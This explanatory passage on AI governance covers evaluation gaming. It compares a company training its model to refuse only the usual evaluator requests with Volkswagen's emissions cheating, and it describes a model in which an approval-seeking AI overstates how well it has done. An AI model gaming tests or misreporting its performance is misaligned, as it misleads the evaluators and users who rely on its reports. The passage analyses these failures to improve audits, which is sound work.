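Fines, customers and public opinion can push a company to satisfy its evaluator without becoming safer. In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise emissions tests and run cleanly only during them. An AI company could do something less blatant, such as training its model to refuse the exact requests that evaluators usually try. Suppose this shallow fix costs $1 million and leaves the power-grid fault in place. With 80% honesty, 90% enforcement and the $1 billion penalty, the expected penalty is $432 million if the evaluator sees through the fix 60% of the time. If its tests are so predictable that it sees through the fix only 5% of the time, the expected penalty is $36 million, and the shallow fix is much cheaper than the $300 million repair.

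A test can also fail without any cheating if it measures the wrong harms. *The Two Genie Game* (Lewis-Sandy, 2026) models a community whose members choose between two AI systems. One seeks the user's approval and overstates how well it has done. The other audits itself by scoring the harm of each possible action and choosing the one with the lowest score. No regulator makes decisions in the model, so it doesn't cover regulators' incentives, but it shows how a sincere audit can certify a harmful product.

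The audit gives each kind of harm a weight, and the community may weigh the same harms differently. For example, the audit might count only deceit, while the community cares equally about deceit and greed. Compared with its rival, the self-auditing system prevents 2 units of harm from deceit but causes 3 extra units from greed. The audit records an improvement of 2, while the community is worse off by 1. Each set of weights can be drawn as an arrow, with deceit on one axis and greed on the other. The two arrows here are 45 degrees apart, and with these amounts of harm the system would benefit the community only if the angle were below about 34 degrees.

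Users may not reject such a system, because each one gets the private benefit while the harm falls on others and may take years to appear. In Lewis-Sandy's calculations, users adopt the certified but harmful system only if it is much more useful to the individual than its approval-seeking rival, by about 0.8 times the most that the rival can exaggerate its own usefulness. Otherwise they stay with the rival, whose harms eventually become obvious. But once everyone has adopted the certified system, they have nothing to compare it with, and nothing in the model makes them switch back.

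An AI audit that covered only what a model says to its users could fail in the same way. The model could get excellent scores for honesty and politeness without being tested on whether it helps attack a power grid. A governance body can reduce this risk by having people a failure would harm, such as grid operators, help decide what the audit measures, and by comparing audit results with accidents after the model's release.
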